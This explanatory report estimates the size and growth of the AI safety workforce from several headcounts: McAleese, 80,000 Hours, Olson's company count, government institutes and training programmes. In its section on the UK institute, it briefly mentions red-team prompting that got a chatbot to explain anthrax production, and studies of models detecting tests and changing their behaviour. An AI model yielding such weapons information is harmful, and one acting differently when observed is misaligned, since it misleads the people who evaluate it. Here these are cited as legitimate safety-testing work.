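Readers persuaded McAleese to change many of the rows, especially in the non-technical table, which originally added up to 93. One reader proposed about 55, mainly because several institutes had few researchers who worked on safety. McAleese removed two organisations and lowered his figures for others, including Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, which went from 10 to 4. But he also raised his non-technical figures for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each, and added eight people at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Together, the changes lowered the total by only seven.

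McAleese also changed the technical table, cutting MIRI from 15 to 10 and the Berkeley centre from 30 to 25, and adding small groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon University. The figure for OpenAI may still have been too high. A later commenter thought that its "scalable alignment" team had only 5 to 10 people before the company set up a larger team of about 20. But McAleese counted authors of OpenAI's safety papers, and some of them may have worked on other teams.

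### Hilton's 300 and 400

In 2022, Benjamin Hilton estimated for 80,000 Hours that about 300 people were working directly on existential risk from AI, two-thirds of them in technical research. He used AI Watch and gave a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. When a reader asked how there could be so few after almost a decade of interest from effective altruists, Hilton replied that his definition was strict. It excluded people who were still training, wider work on AI ethics, and the time he himself had spent writing about the problem.

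His first estimate took three or four hours. For the second, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, he used three methods. He went through the organisations in AI Watch again, adapted Leech's calculation to his own definition, and made small changes to McAleese's categories. The table gives each method's mean in FTEs, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total | Technical share |
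|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 | 56% |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 | 85% |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 | 77% |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |

The method adapted from Leech gives by far the highest technical figure because it includes a small share of a very large group, 90,000 academics. Each tenth of a percentage point added to that share adds 90 people, more than any single row in McAleese's technical table. The estimate also has the widest interval, since nobody knows what the share should be. Hilton adjusted Leech's figures for computer science and added an estimate for relevant academic work in other subjects.

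Hilton combined the results of the three methods by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This gives ∛(196 × 580 × 267), or about 312 people, for technical work and ∛(151 × 100 × 81), or about 107, for governance and strategy. An ordinary average of the technical figures would be 348, because the high figure from the academic method would raise it more. A geometric mean suits estimates that may be wrong by some multiple, because it treats an estimate of half the true value as being as far off as one of double. Hilton rounded the total of 419 to 400, of whom about three-quarters did technical work, and gave a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

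The totals from AI Watch and McAleese differ by only one person, but both methods relied on lists of much the same organisations. This weakens the agreement as confirmation, because both would miss a group unknown to the safety community. The two sources also divide the work differently. AI Watch puts 44% of people in governance and strategy, almost twice the share in McAleese's tables.

AI Watch also had gaps. One of McAleese's readers had searched it a few weeks earlier and could not find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center or Apart Research. But those three groups had only 16 people in McAleese's technical table, while the two methods differ by 71 technical researchers. Most of the difference must have another cause, perhaps Hilton's guesses about how many people at each organisation worked on safety.

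Hilton also estimated that about 800 people had complementary roles, such as managing operations at a safety organisation. He took the ratio of researchers to staff at organisations in AI Watch and applied it to the whole field. The mean was 770, but the 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is close to useless. Wiblin had written in 2017 that about half the staff of a research organisation do jobs other than research, which would imply about 400 supporting people. Hilton's two figures add up to about 1,200, but this total is too uncertain to present as the size of the field.

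80,000 Hours raised its published estimate from 300 to 400 on 19 December 2022. Hilton said that this was a better estimate and not a notable change in the number of researchers. The whole increase was in technical work, which rose from 200 (two-thirds of 300) to 300 (three-quarters of 400). This was to be expected, because he had added two methods that found more technical researchers than AI Watch did. A graph of the two estimates would show the field growing by a third within a year, although only the calculation had changed.

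### The estimates side by side

The year in the table is the one to which each estimate applies.

| Year | Source | Estimate | Who it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A participant | At most 30 | Researchers on existential risk from AI | Memory, ten years later |
| 2017 | Wiblin | Fewer than 100 | People working directly on the problem | Probably based on spending |
| 2017 | Todd | About 30 | Researchers at AI safety groups | Rough guess in 2022 |
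| 2020 | Leech | 37 | Full-time researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum | Personal knowledge |
| 2020 | Vox, quoted by McAleese | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers | Unknown |
| 2021 | Presentation, quoted by McAleese | Fewer than 100 | Full-time technical researchers | Unknown |
| 2022 | Todd | About 100 | Researchers at AI safety groups | Ten groups of ten |
| 2022 | Two forum posts, quoted by McAleese | 100–200 and about 150 | Full-time technical researchers | Unknown |
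| 2022 | Hilton, first estimate | About 300 (100–1,500) | People working directly on existential risk | AI Watch |
| 2022 | McAleese | About 400 (140–761) | FTEs in technical and non-technical research | List of organisations |
| 2022 | Hilton, second estimate | About 400 (200–1,000) | FTEs working directly on existential risk | Geometric mean of three methods |

Vox's figure of 50 covers only technical researchers, so the matching figure for 2022 is about 300, not the 400 at the bottom of the table. That would be a sixfold increase in two years, but estimates of technical researchers for 2022 alone range from about 100 to 300, so much of the apparent growth could come from differences in counting.

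Some of the growth was certainly real. About 69 of McAleese's 277 technical researchers worked at organisations that had started in 2021 or 2022, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture. If none of those people had worked on safety before, and nobody else had joined the field, there would still have been 208 technical researchers in 2020, four times Vox's figure of 50. Older groups did hire people in those two years, and new independent researchers appeared, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Vox's figure was probably too low by the standard McAleese used in 2022.

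## How many people work on AI safety now?

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in the narrow sense, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. No newer count of the whole field seems to exist. Several people who work in the field think 1,100 is too low, and most guesses for 2026 are in the low thousands.

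### How McAleese reached 1,100

McAleese looked for organisations through ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, also gave him data. McAleese told a reader that he had used the AI tool only to find organisations. He made the staff estimates himself, from much the same kinds of evidence as in 2022.

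He tried to include every organisation that focused on or contributed significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The technical list covers misuse of AI as well as misalignment.

The count exists in two versions. The Effective Altruism Forum version has 620 FTEs at technical organisations still active in 2025 and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, or 1,109 in total. The version on LessWrong, a related forum, has 604 at technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones, or 1,104 in total. The LessWrong version is probably the later one, since McAleese had promised readers that he would add organisations. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either total, so both should be rounded to about 1,100. The figures below for single organisations come from the Effective Altruism Forum version.

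A few organisations account for much of the total. The UK's AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs across the two lists, the European AI Office has 50, and Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI have 40 each. But more than half of the technical entries have five FTEs or fewer, and some consist of one person. Groups that small are easy to overlook, which is one reason the total is probably too low.

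The lists also show that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had the largest research group in the field in 2016, has changed direction. The technical list marks it as closed in 2024, and the non-technical list includes it as an advocacy group with five FTEs.

### Arguments over single entries

McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, had 10 FTEs working on safety. One of its members called this a major undercount and estimated 18, after allowing for people on its website who do not work on safety. McAleese's figure for 2022 was 25. The centre may have shrunk since then, but he was more likely guessing from the outside both times.

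McAleese probably overcounted staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge. He gave it 25 FTEs, up from four in 2022. A researcher there said that the centre's work ranged widely over governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to very advanced AI, which would make about six FTEs. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated and offered to lower the figure. The researcher expected similar overcounts at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. A few groups on the list work mainly on present harms.

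The duplicate entry for Apart Research also needs correcting. Deleting the smaller row lowers the technical total from 620 to 610, and deleting the larger one lowers it to 580.

These corrections would lower the total by less than 5%. Adding eight people at Berkeley, removing 19 at the Leverhulme Centre and deleting one of the two Apart rows would reduce it by 21 or 51, depending on which row is deleted.

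The entries for AI companies could be wrong by much more. McAleese gave Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One reader was surprised by how small the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were. McAleese replied that he had tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and had estimated their size from the companies' research agendas and publications. He admitted that his estimates could be too low because the companies were growing quickly.

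He also treated the companies unevenly. The non-technical list gives OpenAI and DeepMind 10 FTEs each but leaves out Anthropic, which has policy staff too. When a reader pointed out the inconsistency, he agreed to include more companies.

### The people who are not on the list

The member of the Berkeley centre had a more basic objection. He thought McAleese had measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations, which is useful to know but is not the number working on AI safety. Some employees of those organisations do other things, but he expected the people who work on AI safety and were missing from the list to outnumber them easily. McAleese agreed that he was using one number as a proxy for the other and said he might add an "other" category.

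The technical list probably misses more people at universities than anywhere else. About 130 of its 620 FTEs are at universities, nearly all of them in the research groups of well-known professors or in centres with a clear interest in safety. If 200 computer science departments each had one unlisted professor with three doctoral students, all working on safety full-time, they would add 800 FTEs, more than the whole list. Nobody knows whether the real number of unlisted university FTEs is nearer 80 or 8,000.

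McAleese suspected this before he made the 2025 list, though his method for that list still mostly found organisations. When Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had updated the 2022 figures, McAleese replied that the number of people working on safety in academia had probably grown faster than the number at new organisations, so the total could be much higher than his model predicted.

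China is another obvious gap. The technical list contains only one clearly Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, which has 10 FTEs. The non-technical list includes the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the China AI Safety and Development Association and Concordia AI, which together have 23 FTEs.

A reader also suggested adding "responsible AI" programmes at American universities, such as one at Carnegie Mellon. Whether they belong in the count depends on the definition of AI safety. Much of the work under that name concerns discrimination and accountability, so adding whole programmes would count many people who do not work on catastrophic risk. A social scientist made a similar point about the very large academic literature on governing AI. Some of it concerns existential risk, so the count should include some of its contributors, but not all.

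Trainees are hard to count because most fellowships last only part of a year. Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a research fellowship in AI safety in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. If they worked full-time for three months on average, they would contribute 500 to 625 FTEs. McAleese counted 20 FTEs at MATS, one of the best-known programmes, which seems to reflect its staff rather than its fellows. Some fellows already have jobs or university places that he counted, so adding every fellow to his total would count those people twice. But a headcount on a summer day that included fellows could be hundreds higher than one that included only permanent staff.

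### Safety staff at the AI companies

AI companies don't publish how many of their employees work on safety. Parmy Olson (2026) asked them for her March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. When they declined to tell her, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to investigate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who did safety-related work.

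Olson counted 373 people working full-time on making AI "safe and trustworthy" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the column's syndicated text in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Olson did not give a percentage. Other websites have repeated a figure of 3.4%, which is 373 out of 11,000, but the share by her count was slightly lower because the companies had more than 11,000 employees.

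Olson's definition was wider than McAleese's. It included people who try to align AI with human values, people who keep systems secure, and people who work on a present harm by trying to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Besides permanent staff with "safety" in their titles, Glass.ai considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug hunters are not employees, so including them seems inconsistent with a count of full-time workers.

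The count probably also missed people. Someone with no LinkedIn profile and a vague title would be very hard to find through a web search. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, though none offered a better one, and xAI did not reply. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. The company said that this "materially understates" how many of its staff work to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety work was part of all its key teams. That may well be true, but a company that wants a reputation for safety has a reason to prefer a higher number, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its own count.

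The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short web commentary on the column, lists about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers are right, about 50 of the 373 were at DeepMind, which fits the reader's estimate that its safety team had more than 40. But Mentat is a secondary source, and its breakdown is much less certain than Olson's total.

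McAleese lists 105 FTEs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind combined, less than a third of Olson's figure for the same three companies plus xAI. Her wider definition and hiring in the six months between the counts must each explain some of the difference. But at Anthropic, McAleese counts 40 and Olson 119, and the company says that even 119 is too low for advanced AI alone. McAleese's company figures are therefore probably too low even by his own definition.

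The 3.4% is harder to interpret than the 373. It is a share of all employees, including those in sales, law and recruitment, so the share of researchers working on safety could be much higher. Olson presents the small number as evidence that the companies care less about safety than they claim. It shows that most of their staff do other things, but one of her own examples suggests that headcount may be a poor measure of effort. She notes that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize.

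### Government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have rounded down or left out the non-technical teams. Either way, the technical staff alone now number about twice the 50 in McAleese's list.

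Most of these people belong in a narrow count. The institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Its red team, for example, used thousands of automated prompts to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It also studies whether models detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Some of its other work, such as a study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, could fall inside or outside the narrow count.

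The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller. The New York Times reports that it will receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British institute has £360 million over an unstated number of years. McAleese put the American centre's staff at 10 FTEs. That figure could be low, because $10 million would pay for 40 people even at $250,000 each, although computing and outside contracts would use up part of the budget.

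Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Of these countries, only China seems to have a government institute in McAleese's lists. If the other six employed 10 to 20 people each, they would add 60 to 120 people. Governments may find it difficult to hire many more, because experienced researchers are expensive. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

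### "A few thousand"

80,000 Hours now uses a much higher figure than the 400 it published in 2022. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), the charity's main article on AI, estimates that "a few thousand people" are focusing their work on the most important risks from AGI. Qureshi cited McAleese's 1,100 but thought it could be an undercount because it included only organisations that explicitly called their work "AI safety". His lists also include the European AI Office and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, so her explanation is not quite right, but the critics of his method agree that the figure is probably too low.

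Her definition is also wider than the one behind the charity's earlier estimates, which covered existential risk from AI. The AGI risks that 80,000 Hours now considers most worrying include people losing control of AI, small groups using it to seize power, easier access to weapons such as engineered viruses, and war. Its list also includes the question of how to treat AI systems if their welfare matters. A biosecurity specialist who works on AI-designed viruses and a philosopher who studies whether AI systems can suffer both easily fit this definition. McAleese would probably have missed them unless they worked at an organisation he already knew.

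The charity gives no calculation for "a few thousand". It has some reason to prefer a low number, because it encourages people to enter the field partly on the grounds that so few others have. The estimate is a little more believable because the charity still chose a figure well above 1,100.

Another 80,000 Hours page, the career guide chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, is harder to reconcile with this. It estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control, and that tens work on each of many other AI risks. Control here means preventing harm even from systems that might be misaligned. Even ten of those other risks with 50 people each would bring the total to only 1,500. To reach 3,000, there would have to be at least one other large group, perhaps people working on misuse or general AI policy, that the guide counts in neither category.

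Todd gave a similar range when a reader asked him how many people worked on each risk. For misalignment, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field, and he thought that many of the other main risks received less attention. The career guide describes William MacAskill as its author's co-founder, so its figure also appears to be Todd's. The two figures are compatible if about 1,000 to 2,000 people work on the problem. His comment is best taken as a claim about the order of magnitude, and it doesn't support a specific figure such as 5,000.

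People can also easily exaggerate how small a workforce of a few thousand is. Qureshi compares it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. One of McAleese's readers cited an official estimate of 690,900 full-time green jobs in the UK alone, but those include work like installing solar panels. AI safety has no equivalent yet because nobody has a finished product to install. McAleese replied that comparable projects vary too much in size to settle the matter, from the Apollo programme, which used about 400,000 people, to Newton's work on gravitation, which he did more or less by himself.

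### Ranges for each definition

McAleese's list gives the firmest range. It totals at least 1,058 FTEs after small corrections to the figures for Berkeley, Leverhulme and Apart. The total rises to about 1,400 if Olson's figure of 373 replaces his figures for the AI companies, and 100 replaces his figure of 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute. The higher total includes some company staff who work on present harms, but leaves out nearly all the academics missing from his list.

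With the same changes, the estimate for technical research is about 600 to 900 people, if most of the company staff in Olson's count are technical. One of McAleese's readers suggested a correction of 50 to 100%, which would instead give about 900 to 1,200, but the evidence for it is weak.

The ranges for people outside the listed organisations are much less certain. A lower limit of 1,500 for everyone focused on catastrophic AI risk seems fairly safe, because it requires adding only a few hundred academics and other unlisted people to the existing list. The upper limit of 5,000 is a generous reading of "a few thousand". It would be too low if Chinese universities or ordinary machine learning departments had many more full-time safety researchers than people in the English-speaking community realise.

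None of these sources attempts a headcount in the broad sense, so the table gives only a lower limit for it.

| Definition | Plausible number, late 2025 to 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research at listed organisations | 600–900 FTEs | McAleese's list, with higher figures for companies and the UK institute at the upper end |
| All narrow safety work at listed organisations | 1,050–1,400 FTEs | The same |
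| Alignment and control, anywhere | 1,000–3,000 people | Todd's two guesses |
| All catastrophic risks from AI, anywhere | 1,500–5,000 people | McAleese's list plus an allowance for missing people; Qureshi's "few thousand" |
| Safety staff at four AI companies, including some work on present harms | About 370 people, or more according to the companies | Olson's count |
| AI safety in the broad sense | More than 1,500 people, with no known upper limit | No headcount exists |

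## How fast has the field grown?

The AI safety workforce, in the narrow sense, has probably grown by about 40% a year since 2022, enough to double every two years. The evidence is mostly McAleese's counts of about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, though rates from 26% to 59% would also fit his lists. The curves he fitted to organisations' founding dates give lower rates, but the newer curve rests on an assumption that makes the field look much too large in its early years.

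### Two counts, three years apart

If a field grows from *A* people to *B* people in *t* years, its annual growth rate is (*B*/*A*)^(1/*t*) − 1. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is therefore 2.75^(1/3) − 1, or 40% a year. Technical research grew from 300 to 600 people, or 26% a year, and non-technical work grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year.

Rounding affects these rates. McAleese's 2022 tables list 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTEs, and his 2025 tables list 604 and 489. Based on these unrounded counts, growth was 30% a year for technical work, 78% for non-technical work and 44% overall.

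McAleese's lists also became more complete, so some of the people he added in 2025 had been in the field all along. Matching the organisations in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* with those in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a rough idea of how many. The table leaves out 90 people he listed under "Other" in 2022, because the later tables don't have that row.

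| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 staff of groups on the 2022 list | 197 | 76 |
| 2025 staff of the same groups | 223 | 166 |
| 2025 staff of groups that existed by 2022 but were not on that list | 143 | 128 |
| 2025 staff of groups that started later | 238 | 195 |

The technical groups on the 2022 list grew by only 13% in three years. Anthropic went from 15 FTEs to 40, but several groups closed, including the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Much more of the growth came from new organisations, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs; METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, with 31; and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29.

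It is harder to tell how many of the 143 technical FTEs at older groups were added since 2022. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for example, dates from 2018 and has 20 FTEs on the 2025 list, but McAleese did not list it in 2022. If all these older groups were as large in 2022 as in 2025, technical staff grew from 340 to 604, or 21% a year. If they had no safety staff in 2022, growth was 45% a year.

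The same calculation gives 34% to 86% for non-technical work and 26% to 59% for the whole field. If the missing groups had half their present staff in 2022, the overall figure is 39%, so the simple calculation from 400 and 1,100 may be about right. The 71% for non-technical work is less reliable, because three of the organisations missing from the 2022 list (the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society) had started by 2018. Together they have 48 FTEs on the later list.

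A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. If at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI in 2015, growth to 1,100 by 2025 was at least 43% a year. But the 30 were all researchers and the 1,100 include campaigners and civil servants, so the real rate could have been somewhat lower.

### Growth rates from founding dates

McAleese did not have a headcount for every year, so he estimated past headcounts from each organisation's founding date and current size. In his 2022 estimate, he assumed that each technical group had grown linearly from zero to its size that year. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals gave growth of 28% a year since 2000.

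In 2025 he used a simpler method, which assumes each organisation has always had its current number of staff. The fitted curve rises by 21% a year. If an organisation grew from one employee to 40, that hiring adds nothing to the growth rate, because the method counts 40 employees from the start. The total rises only when a new organisation appears, so it grows at a similar rate to the number of organisations, which rose by 24% a year.

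Three entries from the 2025 list show how much this matters. Google DeepMind started in 2010 and has 30 FTEs, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley started in 2016 and has 10, and Anthropic started in 2021 and has 40. If each had its 2025 staff from the year it started, the three together would have grown from 40 people in 2016 to 80 in 2025, or 8% a year.

If each organisation instead began with one person and added the same number of people every year, DeepMind would have been six years into a 15-year rise from one person to 30 in 2016, so it would have had 1 + 29 × 6/15, or 12.6 people. The Berkeley centre would have had one, and Anthropic did not yet exist. This assumption lowers the 2016 total from 40 to about 14 and raises the growth rate to 22%.

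Even the straight line probably overstates the number of staff in the early years. Seb Farquhar's review of the field put DeepMind's safety team at three or four full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2016. If DeepMind had 3.5 people and Berkeley had one, the three organisations would have grown by 38% a year.

The full list has the same problem. Ten of its technical groups had started by 2016, and they now have 108 staff. Using that figure for 2016 gives growth from 108 to 604 in nine years, or 21% a year, the same as McAleese's fitted rate. But the field's spending in 2016 suggests that it had about 26 researchers then, or somewhat more. If the real number was 40, growth was 35% a year. McAleese suggested that linear growth in each organisation's staff would be a more realistic assumption, though he noted that it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then stop.

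Lists made in 2025 can also undercount the early years, and so exaggerate growth, because groups that closed long ago are easy to miss. McAleese includes three closed technical groups, but Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with some kind of AI safety programme in 2016. This error is probably smaller than the one from the constant-staffing method, since most of those programmes were tiny. Forty missing groups with half an FTE each would add 20 people to 2016, while the constant-staffing method adds about 26 too many at DeepMind alone.

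McAleese reports that non-technical work has grown by about 30% a year, but he also says that a straight line fits the data well. A straight line means the same number of people are added each year, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. The 30% must therefore be some kind of average since 2010, and it is a poor guide to recent years, when his graphs show growth speeding up.

### The forecast for 2025

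McAleese's 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025. He later counted 604 or 620, depending on the version of his list, so the forecast was about 20% too low.

McAleese's forecast of 484 people was too low mainly because his curve started below his own data. At 28% growth a year, the forecast implies about 230 people in 2022, the year he made it, but he had just counted 277. The same growth rate starting from 277 would have predicted about 580, which is close to the later count.

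This only weakly supports the 28%, because the same person made both counts and searched more thoroughly the second time. His forecast for organisations was much further off. He listed about 20 technical groups in 2022 and expected 40 by 2029, but by 2025 he had found 67 that were still active. He also expected the field to reach 1,000 technical researchers between 2028 and 2030. If it grows 21 to 30% a year from 604, it would get there in 2027 or 2028.

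### Is the field still larger than it looks?

The reader who thought McAleese was still undercounting by 50 to 100% pointed out that he had revised his estimate for 2016 from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. Most of that increase came from the switch to assuming constant staffing, so it is poor evidence that his current count is too low.

The matched lists are a better test. McAleese's 2022 technical list left out groups that now have 143 FTEs, about half as many as the 277 people he counted. Some of those groups were smaller then, and he had already counted some of their members under "Other", so the undercount from this source was below 50%. His count is probably still missing people, but the lower end of the reader's range is easier to defend than the upper end. Groups missing from both lists could make the undercount larger.

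If McAleese missed a third of the field in both years, his totals are too low, but the ratio between them, and so the growth rate, is correct. The rate is wrong only if one year's lists missed a larger share than the other's, as his 2022 lists probably did.

### Training programmes

MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, has grown about as fast as the field. One of McAleese's readers recalled that it had about 31 fellows and six mentors in the summer of 2022. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the number of summer fellows grew by 40% a year. In 2026 MATS also began running three programmes a year.

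By January 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", which would be about 335 people. McAleese's technical count rose by 327 between 2022 and 2025, so MATS alone trained enough people to account for nearly all the increase. But MATS did not cause all of that growth, because some fellows were already in the field or would have entered it anyway, and others now have security or policy jobs that McAleese would not count as technical safety work.

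AI companies also train researchers. The Anthropic Fellows Program has taken on more than 200 people since early 2025, for four months each. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. That would be about 70 people if all 200 had finished, but the company does not say how many have.

Many people who finish research fellowships probably already work in AI safety, take another fellowship, return to their studies or fail to find a job. If three-quarters of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 took new jobs in the field, the listed workforce would more than double in a year, and there is no sign of that in the hiring figures.

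People disagree about whether the newer trainees should count as AI safety researchers in the narrow sense. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that half the people finishing a recent MATS programme could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. A fellow who had attended two cohorts thought the later one was slightly weaker, though he also thought the earlier one had more very incompetent people. He thought most fellows were very concerned about existential risk, but he had met some who were not particularly concerned. If the critic is right, a growing share of new technical researchers are capable engineers who happen to work on safety, and counting people by motive would show slower growth than counting them by job description.

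Training can also lead people into work outside AI safety. A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that his clearest effect on any workshop participant was to make that person want to work on AI safety. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to help make AI more capable at OpenAI.

### Governments and funders

Government institutes account for almost a fifth of the increase of 730 FTEs in McAleese's total since 2022. He lists 135 FTEs at the UK institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and none of the three existed before 2023.

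In 2022 McAleese expected the field to grow because of more funding, wider interest in AI and a better chance of doing useful experiments as current systems came to resemble future ones. He did not mention governments as employers, but his argument about interest fits what happened with them fairly well. He thought that as the technology improved, people would find advanced AI easier to imagine and its risks more urgent.

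Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Julian Hazell, who used to work there, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They turn down or never examine some promising projects because they don't have time. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in a year, so this shortage of time may be easing.

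Some funders deliberately held back growth. Ryan Kidd complains in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that they limited the expansion of young organisations, and that an influential 2022 memo warned against building a mass movement in case it diluted the quality of the field. Kidd runs a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest. But defenders of caution also have a reasonable argument, that newcomers need time to learn a field before they teach the next group.

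### More applicants than places

The growth of AI safety is not limited by a shortage of people who want to work on it. Kidd reports that applications for MATS fellowships are rising by 80% a year and applications from mentors by 120%, while the number of researchers MATS places in the field is rising by only 25%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Casual applicants may account for part of that fall, since the 2025 rate was about 7% among those who completed every stage.

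The field's main shortage is of people who can supervise. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for MATS. They told him that each senior researcher can train only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations with money therefore still turn away junior applicants and hire people who can work alone from the start. The interviews gathered impressions from organisations that MATS chose, but the shortage they describe explains why applications could rise so much faster than employment.

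The number of available supervisors limits how fast the field can grow. To use invented numbers, if a fifth of the field can supervise and each supervisor can take on two new people a year, the workforce can grow by at most 40% a year, however many people apply. Growing quickly also carries a danger, because newcomers lower the share of supervisors until some of them become senior themselves.

Other shortages make this worse. Research managers and experienced heads of operations are hard to find, and without a head of operations a small organisation may be unable to hire anyone else. These vacancies can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have both professional experience and a good knowledge of AI safety. Policy jobs often require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Washington or Brussels.

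AI may reduce junior hiring. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, while juniors tend to accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they are right, headcount could grow more slowly even as the amount of research keeps rising.

### Growth in the rest of AI

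The best recent count of people who build AI covers only the United States. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that about 519,000 people there were working in AI development in March 2026. The estimate includes anyone who directly helps build AI models or the applications around them, such as data scientists, data engineers and some managers.

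Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs from the text of advertisements. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that were for such jobs by the number of people employed in it. For example, 52% of advertisements for data scientists since 2010 were for AI development, so every 100,000 data scientists would add 52,000 to the total. The method assumes that existing workers do the same mix of work that employers are advertising for. If employers are moving towards AI, its share of advertisements will be higher than its share of existing jobs, and the estimate will be too high.

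The total also depends heavily on the definition. Under CSET's earlier, much broader definition, which counted whole occupations, the American AI workforce would be nearly 28 million. Even the narrower figure of 519,000 means there are about 470 AI developers in the United States for each of the 1,100 safety workers McAleese found worldwide. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance at the frontier, because many of those developers build ordinary business software that uses AI. Todd wrote in 2022 that more than 100,000 researchers were making AI more capable, but McAleese thought the number was far lower because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

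The CSET study has no earlier estimate made in the same way to compare with, so it can't give a growth rate for employment. It does show that demand has risen. Employers posted about 331,000 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, a fifth of all such advertisements since January 2010. Their share of all job advertisements fell in 2023 but has risen since 2024.

One of McAleese's readers estimated that the workforce advancing AI was growing by 30 to 40% a year, based partly on machine-learning papers doubling every two years. Company headcounts are better evidence for growth at the frontier. The reader also cited OpenAI, which grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, or nearly 80% a year. That is about twice as fast as the AI safety field. Kidd says the leading companies grew two- to threefold each year, but OpenAI's staff grew more slowly than that over this period.

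McAleese's estimates for technical safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic rose from 55 in 2022 to 85 in 2025, or 16% a year. His 2025 figures are probably too low, but even if he missed half of the safety staff in 2025 and none in 2022, growth would have been 46% a year, still well below OpenAI's overall growth.

Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog commentary on Olson's column, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The company planned to hire mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. If Mentat's figure of about 200 safety staff is right, OpenAI would have to add over 150 more by December to keep the same share of its workforce in safety.

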